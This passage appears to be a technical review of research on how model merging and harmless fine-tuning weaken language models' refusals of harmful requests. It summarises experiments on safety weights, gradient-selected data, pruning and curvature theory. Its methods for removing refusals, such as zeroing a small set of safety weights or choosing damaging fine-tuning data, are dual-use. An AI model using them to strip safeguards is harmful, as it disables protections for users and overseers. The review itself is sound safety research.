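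Zhu ran each prompt through the original model, the six single-update models and the merged model, and compared their hidden states. The non-additive part of the merged model's hidden state is

I = h(merged) − h(original) − [the sum of the six separate changes from h(original)].

Zhu subtracted I from the merged model's hidden state and let the model continue. At the last layer tested, subtracting all of I left the coding score unchanged in all three versions.

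This intervention acted only once, at the end of the prompt, so the interaction could have built up again as the model wrote its answer. Zhu then repeated the subtraction at every position in the prompt and the answer. This made the hidden states at the chosen layers match what the six updates would produce if their effects added up. The model still scored only 0.25 to 0.39. In a 7B model with three updates at a coefficient of 2, tested on standard coding and mathematics benchmarks, a single subtraction recovered at most 4% of the lost performance.

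Making the updates smaller reduced the damage. In the 7B model, lowering the coefficient from 2 to 1 cut the average loss on coding from 30% to about 10%. Zhu concludes that the damage comes from the separate updates, not from the interaction between them. Each update may be harmless by itself, but it shifts the hidden states, and the combined shift can move them to a point where the model no longer works.

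However, removing only a quarter of the interaction at every position raised the coding score in all three versions, by 0.24, 0.10 and 0.01, although it made the models worse at predicting text that the single-task models had written. Zhu does not explain this. The interaction may therefore contribute to the damage, but removing all of it did not restore a working model in any of the tests.

The argument that a company can skip most safety tests has a serious problem. If the company shows that its coding update has an interaction ratio of zero with a safety update, it can predict the combined model from the two single-update models. But to predict how the combined model responds to dangerous requests, it must know how the coding update alone changes those responses, which requires the test it hoped to skip. The ratio measures only non-additivity, so it can be zero even when the coding update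 makes the model less safe. In the example with "Sorry" and "Sure", the ratio is exactly zero, yet adding the coding update to the safety update cuts refusals from 50% to 32%.

The ratio also doesn't reliably identify the better of two merges. Zhu combined the same six updates with four merging methods. TIES had the best coding score (0.84) and the highest ratio (0.93), while plain addition scored 0.42 with a ratio of 0.64. This reversal arises partly because a separate additive prediction was calculated for each method. With one shared prediction, the four ratios were almost identical even though the scores were far apart. The ratio did better in the 7B model, where it ranked the methods correctly in seven of nine conditions, but it hardly varied between methods where the damage was worst.

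In the worst-damaged merges at both sizes, the distance between the merged model's hidden states and those of the single-task models ranked the methods correctly or nearly correctly. This agrees with Cao, Ran and colleagues' finding that hidden states predicted merging losses better than the angle between task vectors did.

### Merges that kept their safety scores

Neither of these studies measured whether merged models comply with harmful requests. *Model Merging and Safety Alignment: One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch* (Hammoud et al., 2024) showed early on that merging a misaligned model with aligned ones can compromise the merged model. More recent work examines merges in which every component is meant to be safe, or at least harmless.

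In *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) trained five versions each of two chat models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, on human or AI preferences about helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness and combinations of these. They compared merging each model's five versions with training a single model on a mixture of all the data. In the table, higher scores are better, and "best" means the highest overall average.

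| Model | Safety on harmful requests | Not refusing harmless requests | Avoiding made-up facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, original | 91.2 | 27.0 | 53.5 |
| Llama-3, plain task arithmetic | 91.4 | 28.3 | 57.3 |
| Llama-3, best data mixture | 92.1 | 50.1 | 55.6 |
| Llama-3, best merge | 89.9 | 69.3 | 58.2 |
| Mistral, original | 78.1 | 74.7 | 62.2 |
| Mistral, plain task arithmetic | 83.9 | 71.0 | 61.0 |
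| Mistral, best data mixture | 81.9 | 75.3 | 62.1 |
| Mistral, best merge | 84.3 | 80.3 | 61.5 |

Merging preserved safety on harmful requests well. Every Llama merge scored within about three points of the original, and every Mistral merge improved on it. Honesty, measured only as a tendency not to make up facts, was preserved less well, falling 0.4 to 6.1 points below the original in every Mistral merge.

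Yang and colleagues conclude that merging is a good alternative to mixing data, because their best merge of the Llama models improved the three qualities by an average of 15.0%, compared with 10.2% for the best mixture. But more than three-quarters of that 15.0% comes from the harmlessness score, which rose because the model refused fewer harmless requests, even though its safety on harmful ones fell slightly. Plain task arithmetic gained only 2.8%, so the advantage is limited to particular merging methods, including the researchers' own.

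Training on one quality also changed others before any merging. Harmlessness training lowered Mistral's score for avoiding made-up facts from 62.2 to 59.0. Honesty training made the same model refuse more harmless requests, lowering its score for answering them from 74.7 to 60.8.

A model can also combine safety with specialist knowledge. In *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs*, Thakkar, Fournier and colleagues interpolated between the task vector of a specialist model and a vector from safety training. The resulting models were safer than the specialist models and remained useful in their fields. This is encouraging for developers who add a safety vector, but it doesn't suggest that a skill update will preserve existing safety training. Thakkar and colleagues developed the method partly because specialist training can weaken safety.

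### Refusals under different merging rules

In *Are we Merging the Right Models?*, Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026) combined one safety update with four skill updates, for mathematics, code, instruction following and multilingual tasks. They trained all five with LoRA on Qwen 3.5 models and measured how often each merged model refused harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set. With the usual amount of training, the merged 4B model refused 25.5% of requests under simple averaging, 42.0% under task arithmetic and 53.5% under TIES. All three methods merged the same updates, so the angles between the updates were also the same.

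Simple averaging of five updates shrinks each one to a fifth of its size, which probably explains much of the method's low score. Another method, Greedy Soup, adds an update only if it improves the merged model's accuracy. Accuracy did not include refusals, so Greedy Soup did not select for safety, and its 4B merges never refused more than 23% of harmful requests.

Training the updates for three times as long raised refusals under TIES to 68.5% in the 4B model. Kozodoi and colleagues recommend longer training with methods like TIES, and suggest that it strengthens safety as well as accuracy. But in the 2B model, the same change reduced refusals under TIES from 36.0% to 16.5%, a result that doesn't support their advice for this method.

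### Weakening an update without adding another

Averaging adds other updates and also shrinks the safety update. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, ran an experiment that isolates the second effect, although their aim was to reverse the overconfidence that instruction tuning causes. They interpolated between the weights of an instruction-tuned model and its pre-trained version, which roughly amounts to scaling the whole instruction-tuning update by a factor between 0 and 1, with no second update to interfere with it.

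The table gives scores on ToxiGen, a test concerning hateful statements, and for one model on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions.

| Share of the update kept | Gemma-3-12B, ToxiGen | Gemma-3-12B, IFEval | Qwen2.5-7B, ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 43.2 | 19.4 | 60.3 |
| 50% | 43.3 | 47.5 | 58.5 |
| 90% | 58.2 | 76.2 | 58.1 |
| 100% | 86.4 | 77.1 | 82.8 |

Removing a tenth of the instruction-tuning update barely affected Gemma's ability to follow instructions, but its ToxiGen score fell by 28 points, about two-thirds of the gain from instruction tuning. Qwen lost its entire gain. If the score had changed in proportion to the update, Gemma would have lost only about four points. A developer who tested only instruction following would have missed the drop.

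Scores on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, changed much less. Gemma's rose from 56.4% to 58.3% when it kept 90% of the update, and Qwen's from 58.4% to 62.1%. Higher scores are worse here, but WMDP doesn't test whether a model will help someone use hazardous knowledge, so the small change is weak evidence about refusals.

Hu and colleagues argue that a merge is always at least as safe as the public pre-trained model. Their scores don't quite support this, because every Qwen merge did worse than the pre-trained model on ToxiGen, though by no more than 2.5 points. Matching the pre-trained model would also be a low standard for a company whose customers expect the safety of the instruction-tuned model.

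It is less clear what Gemma lost. Hu and colleagues describe ToxiGen as a test of generated toxicity, but in the evaluation software they used, the task is to judge whether a given statement is hateful. The pre-trained Gemma and three of its merges all scored exactly 43.2%, as they would if they gave the same answer to every statement. Gemma may therefore have lost the ability to recognise hateful statements in a yes-or-no test, and the toxicity of the models' own writing could have changed more or less than the score suggests.

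### When refusal survives and recognition does not

Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, tested recognition and refusal separately. They trained one copy of the small chat model Gemma-3-1B to grade medical prompts on a four-level scale of harm, and another to refuse jailbreaks. The cosine similarity between the two task vectors was 0.011. They merged the two copies with equal weights, using each of four methods.

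| Model | Correct harm grades | Jailbreaks refused | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.3% | 28.7% | 92.9% |
| Trained to grade harm | 77.0% | 0.8% | 100.0% |
| Trained to refuse | 0.8% | 88.0% | 73.8% |
| Four merges | 0.6–12.9% | 81.1–85.3% | 72.9–81.0% |

The four merges preserved refusal almost entirely but nearly eliminated grading, even though both updates concern safety and are nearly orthogonal. A tester who measured only refusals would have judged all of them successful.

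The merged models may still be able to recognise harm. Random guessing among four grades would be right about 25% of the time, and all four merges scored far below that, so they may often have refused or answered in prose instead of giving a grade. That would be just as bad for a company that relied on the grades to filter requests, but the cause would be a change of answer format.

Choudhary and colleagues attribute the imbalance to size. The refusal model had trained on 262,000 examples and the grading model on about 9,000, and in each layer the refusal update was four to five times as long as the grading update. When they retrained the refusal model on 9,000 examples, three of the four merges still graded no more than 10.5% of prompts correctly. The fourth reached 20.0%, but its refusal rate fell to 29.2%. Size seems to be only part of the explanation, since no merge had both abilities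 even when the training sets were about equal.

A simpler possibility is that half of the grading update isn't enough to make the model give grades. Averaging two models halves both updates, and the ToxiGen results suggest that some abilities disappear after a much smaller reduction. Applying half of the grading update to the original model, without the refusal update, would test this. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much of the loss came from the refusal update and how much from the halving.

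The second row of the table shows the effect of a single update, with no merging. Training the model to grade medical prompts lowered its refusal of jailbreaks from 28.7% to 0.8%. The trained model probably answered many of them with a harm grade, which counts as not refusing, so it didn't necessarily help with 99% of them. Even so, the update greatly changed how the model treats prompts outside its training task.

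## Why does harmless fine-tuning weaken refusals when geometry says it should not?

A hundred harmless training examples can be enough to make a chat model comply with most of the dangerous requests it used to refuse. This would practically never happen if fine-tuning moved the weights in a random direction. The calculation behind that prediction is correct, but fine-tuning doesn't move the weights randomly. Researchers disagree about what determines the direction, and no explanation yet lets a provider reliably predict which fine-tunes on harmless data will weaken refusals.

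### Refusals after a hundred harmless examples

In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning safety-trained chat models on ordinary, harmless instruction data weakened their refusals. The effect persists in newer models, but its size varies widely. In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.2, Qwen3 and Gemma-3 models on harmless data translated across nine languages. Compliance with adversarial requests rose four-fold in some settings, and the outcome depended heavily on the languages used for training and testing. A provider who tests only in English could therefore miss a loss of refusals in another language.

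Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, started from two chat models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and made two versions of each with extra safety training, one on 256 examples and one on about 10,000. They then fine-tuned every version on Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and answers. To measure safety, they had another model judge the answers to HEx-PHI, a set of harmful requests. The attack success rate is the share of these requests that received unsafe answers. Training all the weights on 100 examples took only 25 steps, with five passes through the data and batches of 20.

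| Model | Before | 100 examples, all weights | 100 examples, LoRA | 5,000 examples, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, as released | 6.2% | 75.4% | 2.4% | 44.8% |
| Llama, 256 safety examples | 0% | 85.7% | 24.5% | 58.8% |
| Llama, 10,000 safety examples | 0% | 59.6% | 11.0% | 31.2% |
| Qwen, as released | 7.3% | 63.6% | 4.5% | 9.1% |
| Qwen, 256 safety examples | 0% | 72.4% | 0.1% | 21.2% |
| Qwen, 10,000 safety examples | 0% | 67.5% | 2.5% | 16.7% |

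Extra safety training brought the attack success rate down to zero but did little to protect the models when all their weights were later fine-tuned on harmless data. After fine-tuning on Dolly, a second harmless dataset, the rate was between 64.5% and 79.6%. How the model had learned to refuse didn't matter much either. When Guo and colleagues taught refusals through preference training instead of examples, the rate still rose from 0% to 67%.

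However, these were rough fine-tunes. The released Llama model's score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, fell from 68.6% to 55.0% after the same 100 examples, and a company would probably notice the drop and discard the model. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) criticises earlier safety work for its "seemingly random" training settings and argues that fine-tuning should aim at a specific capability. The 100-example runs are open to that criticism because they weren't meant to teach the model anything in particular. The Qwen result is harder to dismiss, because the released model lost less than five points on MMLU while its attack success rate rose by 56 points.

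The LoRA columns matter more for the software company. Training on 100 examples did not make the released models less safe, but training on 5,000 raised the released Llama model's attack success rate from 6.2% to 44.8%. LoRA is a common training method, and 5,000 examples is a plausible amount of data. The model's MMLU score fell by only about three points, so a tester who checked only general ability would have seen little wrong. The released Qwen model barely changed under the same treatment, so the method and dataset alone don't determine the outcome.

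### Do the harmless examples conflict with safety?

One natural explanation is gradient conflict. A training step that improves the answer to a harmless request may also, to first order, make refusals less likely. If a few examples cause most of this effect, removing them should keep the model safe.

Guo and colleagues tested this on Llama. They ranked Alpaca examples by how closely their gradients matched the gradient from training on openly harmful answers, then fine-tuned on the 100 that matched least. They repeated the selection with a second ranking method, from earlier work on outliers in harmless data. The table gives the attack success rate after fine-tuning all the weights.

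| Llama version | 100 random examples | Least conflict, gradient matching | Least conflict, second method |
|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 76.2% | 52.7% | 66.7% |
| 256 safety examples | 83.0% | 54.2% | 61.8% |
| 10,000 safety examples | 63.4% | 54.6% | 70.6% |

Choosing the least conflicting examples reduced the damage in five of the six comparisons, in one case by almost 29 points, but the attack success rate never fell below 52%. In the sixth, the low-conflict examples did worse than random ones. That result may be noise, because a separate run on 100 Alpaca examples gave 59.6% for the same model.

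These results don't settle whether gradient conflict is the primary cause, though Guo and colleagues take them to rule it out. The ranking is relative, so the 100 least conflicting examples in a dataset may still conflict with safety. It is also computed before training, and gradients can change early in training, as they did in CLIP. The experiment does show that a provider can't make a harmless dataset safe by filtering it this way.

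### What a random update would do

Springer and colleagues state the optimistic prediction as a theorem before they argue against it. They measure safety as the average log-probability that the model gives to safe answers. Near a well-trained model, a small weight change Δ reduces this by about

½ΔᵀFΔ,

where F is the Fisher information matrix. F records how strongly the model's output probabilities on safety prompts respond to a change in each direction, much as Σ does for a task's features in Störk's formula. The approximation assumes that the model starts with ideal answers to those prompts, so the loss has no slope there, only curvature. An appendix replaces this with a weaker assumption about the curvature.

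If Δ points in a random direction, about d/n of its squared length lies in the subspace spanned by the d sensitive directions. In the earlier example, with d = 1,000 and n = 7 billion, that share is one part in seven million, so the component of Δ in the sensitive subspace is about 1/2,600 as long as Δ. With 1,000 sensitive directions, the share of squared length typically varies by only 4% or 5% of its own value from one random update to another. An update of the same length that lay wholly within the sensitive subspace would do, on average, seven million times as much damage.

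Even a small share can do a lot of damage if F is very large in those directions, because the damage is the product of the two. The main problem, though, is that trained updates don't behave like random ones, as the experiments on CLIP and Qwen2.5 showed. Springer and colleagues add that F changes as the weights move, so directions that were harmless at the start of training may become harmful later.

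### How the path of training could bend

The more interesting part of their argument grants the optimist a good start. Suppose the first training step really is almost orthogonal to everything that matters for safety. Springer and colleagues prove that training can still drift into the sensitive subspace, under three conditions that they call the Alignment Instability Condition:

1. Safety is sensitive to only a few directions, and sharply so. (This doesn't require those directions to serve safety alone, which Ponkshe et al. (2026), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, dispute.)
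2. The initial gradient of the fine-tuning loss, g, is nearly orthogonal to those directions.
3. The gradient turns towards those directions as training proceeds. This is curvature coupling.

To see how the third condition works, treat training as a smooth path and write t for the training time. To second order, the weights have then moved by

−t g + ½t²(∇g)g,

where ∇g is the matrix of second derivatives of the fine-tuning loss. The first term is the initial direction, which is safe by assumption. The second is the effect of the gradient changing along the way, and nothing requires it to be orthogonal to the sensitive directions.

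In an invented model, two weights, a and b, both start at zero. The fine-tuning loss is −a − ab, and the safety loss is ½ × 1,000 × b², which depends only on b. At the start, the fine-tuning loss falls only when a increases, so the first step is exactly orthogonal to b, the safety-sensitive direction. But once a is positive, increasing b also lowers the fine-tuning loss, so b initially grows as about ½t², where t is training time.

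| Training time | a | b | Angle between update and sensitive direction | Safety loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.005 | 87° | 0.0125 |
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.020 | 84° | 0.2 |

Doubling the training time multiplies b by four and the safety loss by sixteen, because the loss is proportional to the square of b. Springer and colleagues derive this fourth-power law. The finished update is nearly orthogonal to the sensitive direction at both times, so checking the angle would show a change of only three degrees.

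The paper's description of safety loss as "inevitable" tends to obscure that the theorem is conditional. If a fine-tune has no curvature coupling, the theorem doesn't predict damage. The fourth-power law also covers only part of training. If the first step overlaps even slightly with the sensitive directions, the damage at first grows with the square of time, and fourth-power growth can dominate only later. Much later, the approximation stops being accurate.

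The proof also has a gap. It omits an error term that can grow as the third power of time t, which is larger than the fourth power when t is small, so the bound as written doesn't establish fourth-power growth. The law may still be right in many cases, and it holds in the example above because the safety loss there is exactly quadratic. But it needs either a tighter proof or a direct measurement.

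### What Springer and colleagues measured

The researchers fine-tuned two chat models, Qwen3-1.7B and LLaMA-3.2-3B, on several small datasets, both with LoRA and by updating all the weights. They then gave each fine-tuned model 520 harmful requests from the AdvBench test set, and another model scored the answers for harmfulness from 1 to 5.

| Training data | Qwen3, LoRA | Qwen3, all weights | LLaMA-3.2, LoRA | LLaMA-3.2, all weights |
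|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.07 | 2.15 | 1.10 | 1.77 |
| 100 random Alpaca examples | 2.68 | 2.92 | 1.31 | 1.76 |
| 100 school mathematics problems | 3.63 | 3.42 | 1.10 | 1.38 |
| 100 Alpaca examples chosen by gradient | 3.15 | 3.68 | 1.18 | 3.70 |
| 100 openly harmful answers | 4.55 | 3.98 | 4.89 | 4.51 |

Fine-tuning on a hundred school mathematics problems raised Qwen3's harmfulness score from 1.24 to 3.63, most of the way to its score after training on openly harmful answers. The same problems had no effect on LLaMA-3.2 under LoRA. Two of the LLaMA-3.2 scores are 0.01 points below the original, although Springer and colleagues write that all fine-tuning increased harmfulness. Qwen3 was trained at twice the learning rate, so it's unclear how much of the difference comes from the models themselves.

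The gradient-selected Alpaca examples were chosen because their gradients resemble those of harmful data. Although they were selected for an older model, Llama 2, they still did far more damage than random examples when all of LLaMA-3.2's weights were trained (3.70 against 1.76). Gradient conflict can therefore make a harmless dataset more damaging, but the results from Guo and colleagues suggest that low conflict doesn't keep a model safe.

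Springer and colleagues tested only the first of the curvature theory's three conditions. They computed the gradients of 100 safe answers, compressed them to 4,096 dimensions for each weight matrix, and found that a few directions accounted for most of F. This concentration is partly a product of the method, because 100 gradients can't produce more than 100 sensitive directions, however many the model has. The steep decline in sensitivity within those 100 is more informative.

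Guo and colleagues offer a better comparison because they used 100 refusals and 100 answers to science questions. The strongest direction accounted for 49% of the measured sensitivity for refusals and 27% for science answers. Refusals seem to depend on fewer directions, though perhaps only because they all use similar words.

Springer and colleagues also computed an overlap score for each fine-tune by evaluating ΔᵀFΔ on the finished update Δ. When they trained all the weights, fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or openly harmful answers gave high scores, while fine-tuning on ordinary harmless datasets gave much lower ones. This is evidence that damaging updates reach the sensitive directions, but it has three weaknesses.

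The score didn't clearly separate the Alpaca examples chosen by gradient from ordinary harmless data, although those examples raised LLaMA-3.2's harmfulness as much as bad medical advice did. The mathematics problems also scored low, even though they raised Qwen3's harmfulness to 3.42. The score was therefore better at identifying datasets with bad content than at identifying harmless-looking ones that did damage, which are the ones a provider needs help with. Because it uses only the finished update, it also can't show whether the update turned towards the sensitive directions during training or pointed there from the start.

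The overlap score did not track harmfulness under LoRA. Springer and colleagues suspect either that LoRA adds strong new directions to the weight matrices, which would make an F computed from the original model less reliable, or that the score needs second-order terms. They tested neither idea. This seriously limits the score's usefulness, since so many customers train with LoRA.

The rest of the theory is still an assumption. The experiments don't show whether the first steps were nearly orthogonal to the sensitive directions, and they don't measure curvature coupling, which would currently take too much compute. They also don't track safety during training, which is necessary to test the fourth-power law. Guo and colleagues' results can't test the law either. Their released Llama model had an attack success rate of 75.4% after 25 steps and 71.2% after 1,250, so the rise was over by the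 first measurement.

Some outside evidence shows that curvature matters. *A loss curvature account of fine-tuning fragility* fine-tuned Pythia-70M, a very small language model, and then trained it again on its original kind of data. It split the loss of the fine-tuned behaviour at each step into a first-order part and a curvature part. The curvature part mattered more when the fine-tuning data was mixed with less pre-training data, and it could erase the behaviour even when the gradients from the two kinds of data didn't conflict.

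But this is the curvature of the old behaviour's loss, which means a step can do damage even where that loss has no slope. Springer and colleagues' third condition concerns the curvature of the new task's loss, which bends the training path. The Pythia experiment doesn't test that condition.

### A pull towards earlier training

In *A Gravitational Interpretation of Fine-Tuning Reversion*, Poppi and Lukas (2026) suggest that the cause lies in the model's training history. Pre-training is long and safety training is short, so they picture the safety-trained model as slightly displaced from a state that pre-training established much more firmly. Later fine-tuning, even on harmless data, then tends to move the model back toward that state.

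They defined a reversion direction, which points from the safety-trained model's hidden states back towards that earlier state, and tracked how closely the movement of the hidden states during fine-tuning aligned with it. The cosine between the two was 0.43 after a single update and 0.65 by step 20, so the share of the movement along this direction, given by the squared cosine, rose from 18% to 42%.

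Every measured cosine was above the 99th percentile for random directions. That threshold is easy to exceed, because hidden states vary much more in some directions than in others, so two unrelated changes to a model can have a higher cosine than two random vectors.

Poppi and Lukas's intervention is more convincing. When they blocked movement along the reversion direction during training, the model's harmfulness after 100 steps was 8.5% instead of 19.0%, and it learned its task almost as well. Movement along this direction seems to cause a good part of the damage. But blocking it also changed the final cosine with the direction from 0.65 to −0.21, so the model ended up somewhat in the opposite direction, which may explain some of the benefit. Poppi and Lukas don't claim that only this direction matters for safety.

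If Poppi and Lukas are right, Springer and colleagues' second condition may often fail. A cosine of 0.43 after one update is far from orthogonal, and we don't need a bending path to explain damage that starts at the first step. The two results could still be compatible, because Poppi and Lukas measured hidden states and the condition concerns weights. A weight change can be almost orthogonal to the sensitive weight directions and still change the hidden states a lot.

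Guo and colleagues' results only partly fit the idea of reversion. On StrongReject, another test of harmful requests, the released Llama model resisted 44.8% of requests. The version trained on 10,000 safety examples resisted 90.5%, but this fell to 47.0% after fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, which looks like a return to the released model. On HEx-PHI, though, the released model had an attack success rate of 6.2% and the fine-tuned one ended at 59.6%. If the model was reverting, it went well past the released version, perhaps towards the pre-trained one.

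*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes models whose alignment was shaped during pre-training and which were then turned into assistants. Training the assistants further, on a substantial number of tokens of Python and multiple-choice questions, did not return their alignment to its level at the end of pre-training. The paper limits this finding to its own training setup, and a model's general alignment isn't the same as its refusals. Still, the result implies that a pull towards earlier training can't be equally strong in every model.

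### Refusals as a narrow set of answers

*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Chen and Dong, 2026) explains the weakening of refusals through the probabilities of answers instead of directions in weight space. Fine-tuning on an example raises the probability of the training answer and lowers the probability of the answers the model would otherwise have given. The paper separates these effects into a driving force, which comes from the training data, and a rebound force, which comes from the model's own current answers.

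In the simplest version of their formula, a model that refuses with probability r has a rebound force of

−r N₊ + (1 − r) N₋.

N₊ measures how narrow the refusals are. It is the sum of the squared probabilities of their possible next words, so it is 1 if every refusal opens with "Sorry" and 0.1 if there are ten equally common openings. N₋ is the same measure for the other answers. For a model that refuses 90% of the time and has ten equally common ways to comply, the rebound force is −0.89 if all its refusals open the same way and −0.08 if they have ten equally common openings. Refusals that all open the same way should therefore be much easier to undo.

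The formula also multiplies both forces by r(1 − r), which offers a simpler explanation for why models often hold steady for several steps and then fail quickly. Suppose each step divides the odds of a refusal by about 2.7. A model that starts out refusing 99% of the time refuses 83% of the time after three steps and 20% after six. Springer and colleagues count this pattern in favour of their theory, but it is weak evidence for a curved path because it can appear even when every step has the same effect on the odds.

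To test the role of narrowness, Huang and colleagues gave pre-trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B basic instruction training. They then taught the models to refuse, using four datasets that ranged from a single fixed refusal to refusals in many styles, and fine-tuned them on either harmful answers or harmless Alpaca data. In both cases, models with narrower refusals lost their safety faster, even when compared from the same starting level of safety.

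The harmless fine-tuning data came from Alpaca, which was already familiar to the models from their basic instruction training. Huang and colleagues find that models adapt faster to data they have seen before, so part of the lost safety may reflect a return to familiar training. This does not undermine the comparison between narrow and varied refusals, because all the models had the same training history.

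The theory has more trouble explaining why harmless data should affect refusals at all. A chat model doesn't refuse a request for a recipe, so training on recipes doesn't directly make refusals less likely. In the full formula, the effect depends on the neural tangent kernel between the training prompt and the refused prompt, which is another way of describing spillover. Huang and colleagues didn't measure this kernel because computing it is intractable for models of this size. They describe their experiments as consistent with the theory and don't claim to have measured the forces.

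They also assume that the kernel's relative pattern stays fairly stable during training, whereas Springer and colleagues' mechanism depends on the gradient changing direction. Tracking how gradients on dangerous requests change over the first few dozen steps of a harmless fine-tune would help decide between the two accounts.

Guo and colleagues' own explanation is closer to this one. They think fine-tuned models still recognise harmful requests but no longer turn that recognition into a refusal. When they translated the fine-tuned model's hidden states into word scores layer by layer, the scores for refusal words still rose in the later layers, but the scores for compliance words rose more. Copying the final layer's hidden state from the safe model into the fine-tuned one restored 97% of the safe model's preference for refusing. This result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the final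 hidden state directly determines the model's choice of word, so copying it would restore the preference wherever the damage had occurred.

The ease of repair is better evidence. Ten safety examples brought the attack success rate back to 0% after the 100-example fine-tunes, and 50 were enough after the 5,000-example ones. Ten examples could hardly teach a model from scratch which requests are dangerous, so most of that knowledge had probably survived. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning* (Bach et al., 2026) describes a method that also reduces harmful responses after fine-tuning while keeping the new skill, by using geometry that the original and fine-tuned models share. A provider could easily add ten safety examples to every customer's fine-tune, but would still have to test afterwards whether the model refuses harmful requests.

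## Does safety have its own directions in the weights?

A provider needs both the update and a list of the weight directions that carry the model's refusals to show that a coding update is nearly orthogonal to those directions. The provider has only the update. Without the list, nobody can check the first premise of the argument for testing an update only in its own domain. Researchers have proposed several such lists since 2024. Some do identify weights or directions involved in refusals, but an update can avoid these and still weaken refusals.

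### Deleting the weights that refusals depend on

The best-known evidence that safety has its own weights comes from Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*. They gave each weight w in Llama-2-7B-chat and Llama-2-13B-chat an importance score of |w × ∂L/∂w|, averaged over examples, which estimates how much the loss L would change if w were set to zero. They calculated the scores separately on refusals of harmful requests and on ordinary instructions, then selected the weights that scored highly on refusals but not on ordinary instructions.

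With fewer than 3% of its weights set to zero, the 7B model refused almost none of 100 harmful requests. Its average accuracy on six standard tests fell from 0.58 but stayed above 0.5. Preserving that accuracy required leaving the shared weights intact. When Wei and colleagues zeroed the weights with the highest safety scores, including shared ones, accuracy fell to about 0.35.

The tests offer two or four answers per question, so guessing would score about 0.375. A model at 0.5 has lost roughly two-fifths of its advantage over guessing, more than the "mild" effect the paper describes. A second method preserved more accuracy. It removed a few directions from each weight matrix after excluding the part that ordinary instructions rely on. In one edit, accuracy stayed at 0.58 while the model stopped refusing 71% of harmful requests under normal use and over 90% under two kinds of attack.

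Later work has found much the same with other components. *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2026) reviews two studies from 2025. In one, removing a set of safety neurons sharply reduced safety. In the other, removing a single attention head multiplied the rate of harmful answers by 16. *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (2026) makes the strongest such claim, that safety mechanisms rely on less than 1% of a model's parameters. Safety is less clearly separate from other abilities. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) describes earlier work in which intervening on about 5% of neurons restored 90% of safety behaviour, but those neurons overlapped significantly with the ones for helpfulness.

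### Protecting the same weights

If refusals depend on a small set of weights, an update that doesn't change those weights should not affect refusals. Wei and colleagues also tested this, by fine-tuning the 7B model on harmless Alpaca examples while freezing the weights with the highest safety scores. The table gives the share of harmful requests that the model no longer refused.

| Share of weights frozen | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
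|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 53% | 91% | 94% |
| 19% | 40% | 91% | 94% |
| 48% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
| 67% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

An update that doesn't change a weight is exactly orthogonal to that weight's direction. The updates in the last row were therefore orthogonal to two-thirds of the available weight directions, and the researchers had chosen those directions for their importance to safety. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, refusals had still collapsed almost as completely as they did with nothing frozen. Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning creates new pathways around the original safety mechanism.

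Li and colleagues note that two groups have since reported that freezing safety regions during fine-tuning does preserve safety. One of those groups froze a block of middle layers. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested layer freezing on several model families with openly harmful training data. Freezing helped preserve refusals in some models when the data contained only a few harmful examples, but failed when there were more. In the failed cases, the damage had moved to unfrozen layers. *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (2026) describes a defence that uses safety data to choose new coordinates for the weights, then freezes the entries that matter most in those coordinates.

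### Do different datasets pick out the same weights?

A list of safety weights is more useful if it doesn't depend on the particular harmful requests used to make it. Li and colleagues ran four published methods for finding safety regions, including that of Wei and colleagues, on ten sets of safety data each. They measured agreement as the number of components in all ten regions divided by the number in at least one. They could not reproduce the method that selects whole layers. For the other three, agreement was mostly between 0.28 and 0.72. Agreement fell sharply once they removed the components that ordinary instructions also use, dropping from 0.62 to 0.16 for one neuron-selecting method on Llama-2-7B-chat.

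They conclude that current methods don't reliably find a stable region. The scores are weaker evidence for this than they look, because a component counts as agreement only if it appears in all ten regions. If the regions are equal in size, a score of 0.3 could mean that all ten share anywhere from a third to four-fifths of their components. *NeST* (2026) reports that it selects largely the same safety neurons for two different sets of harmful prompts, which is a much easier test to pass.

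The fall in agreement after removing shared components is the more serious problem, because the part of the region that seemed specific to safety also varied most with the data.

### The difference between a base model and its chat version

A second way to look for safety directions is to see where safety training moved the weights. Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, took each weight matrix of a chat model and subtracted the base model's version:

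V = W_chat − W_base.

V is in effect a task vector for everything that turned the base model into a chat model, so it covers following instructions as well as refusing. After a customer fine-tunes the model with LoRA, Safe LoRA multiplies the update in selected layers by a matrix built from V. This is meant to keep the part of the update that lies along V's directions and discard the rest.

Safe LoRA reverses the first premise. The optimist hopes that a coding update is orthogonal to the safety directions, but Safe LoRA treats the orthogonal part of the update as dangerous. If V's directions were the ones that refusals are sensitive to, confining an update to them would be the worst choice.

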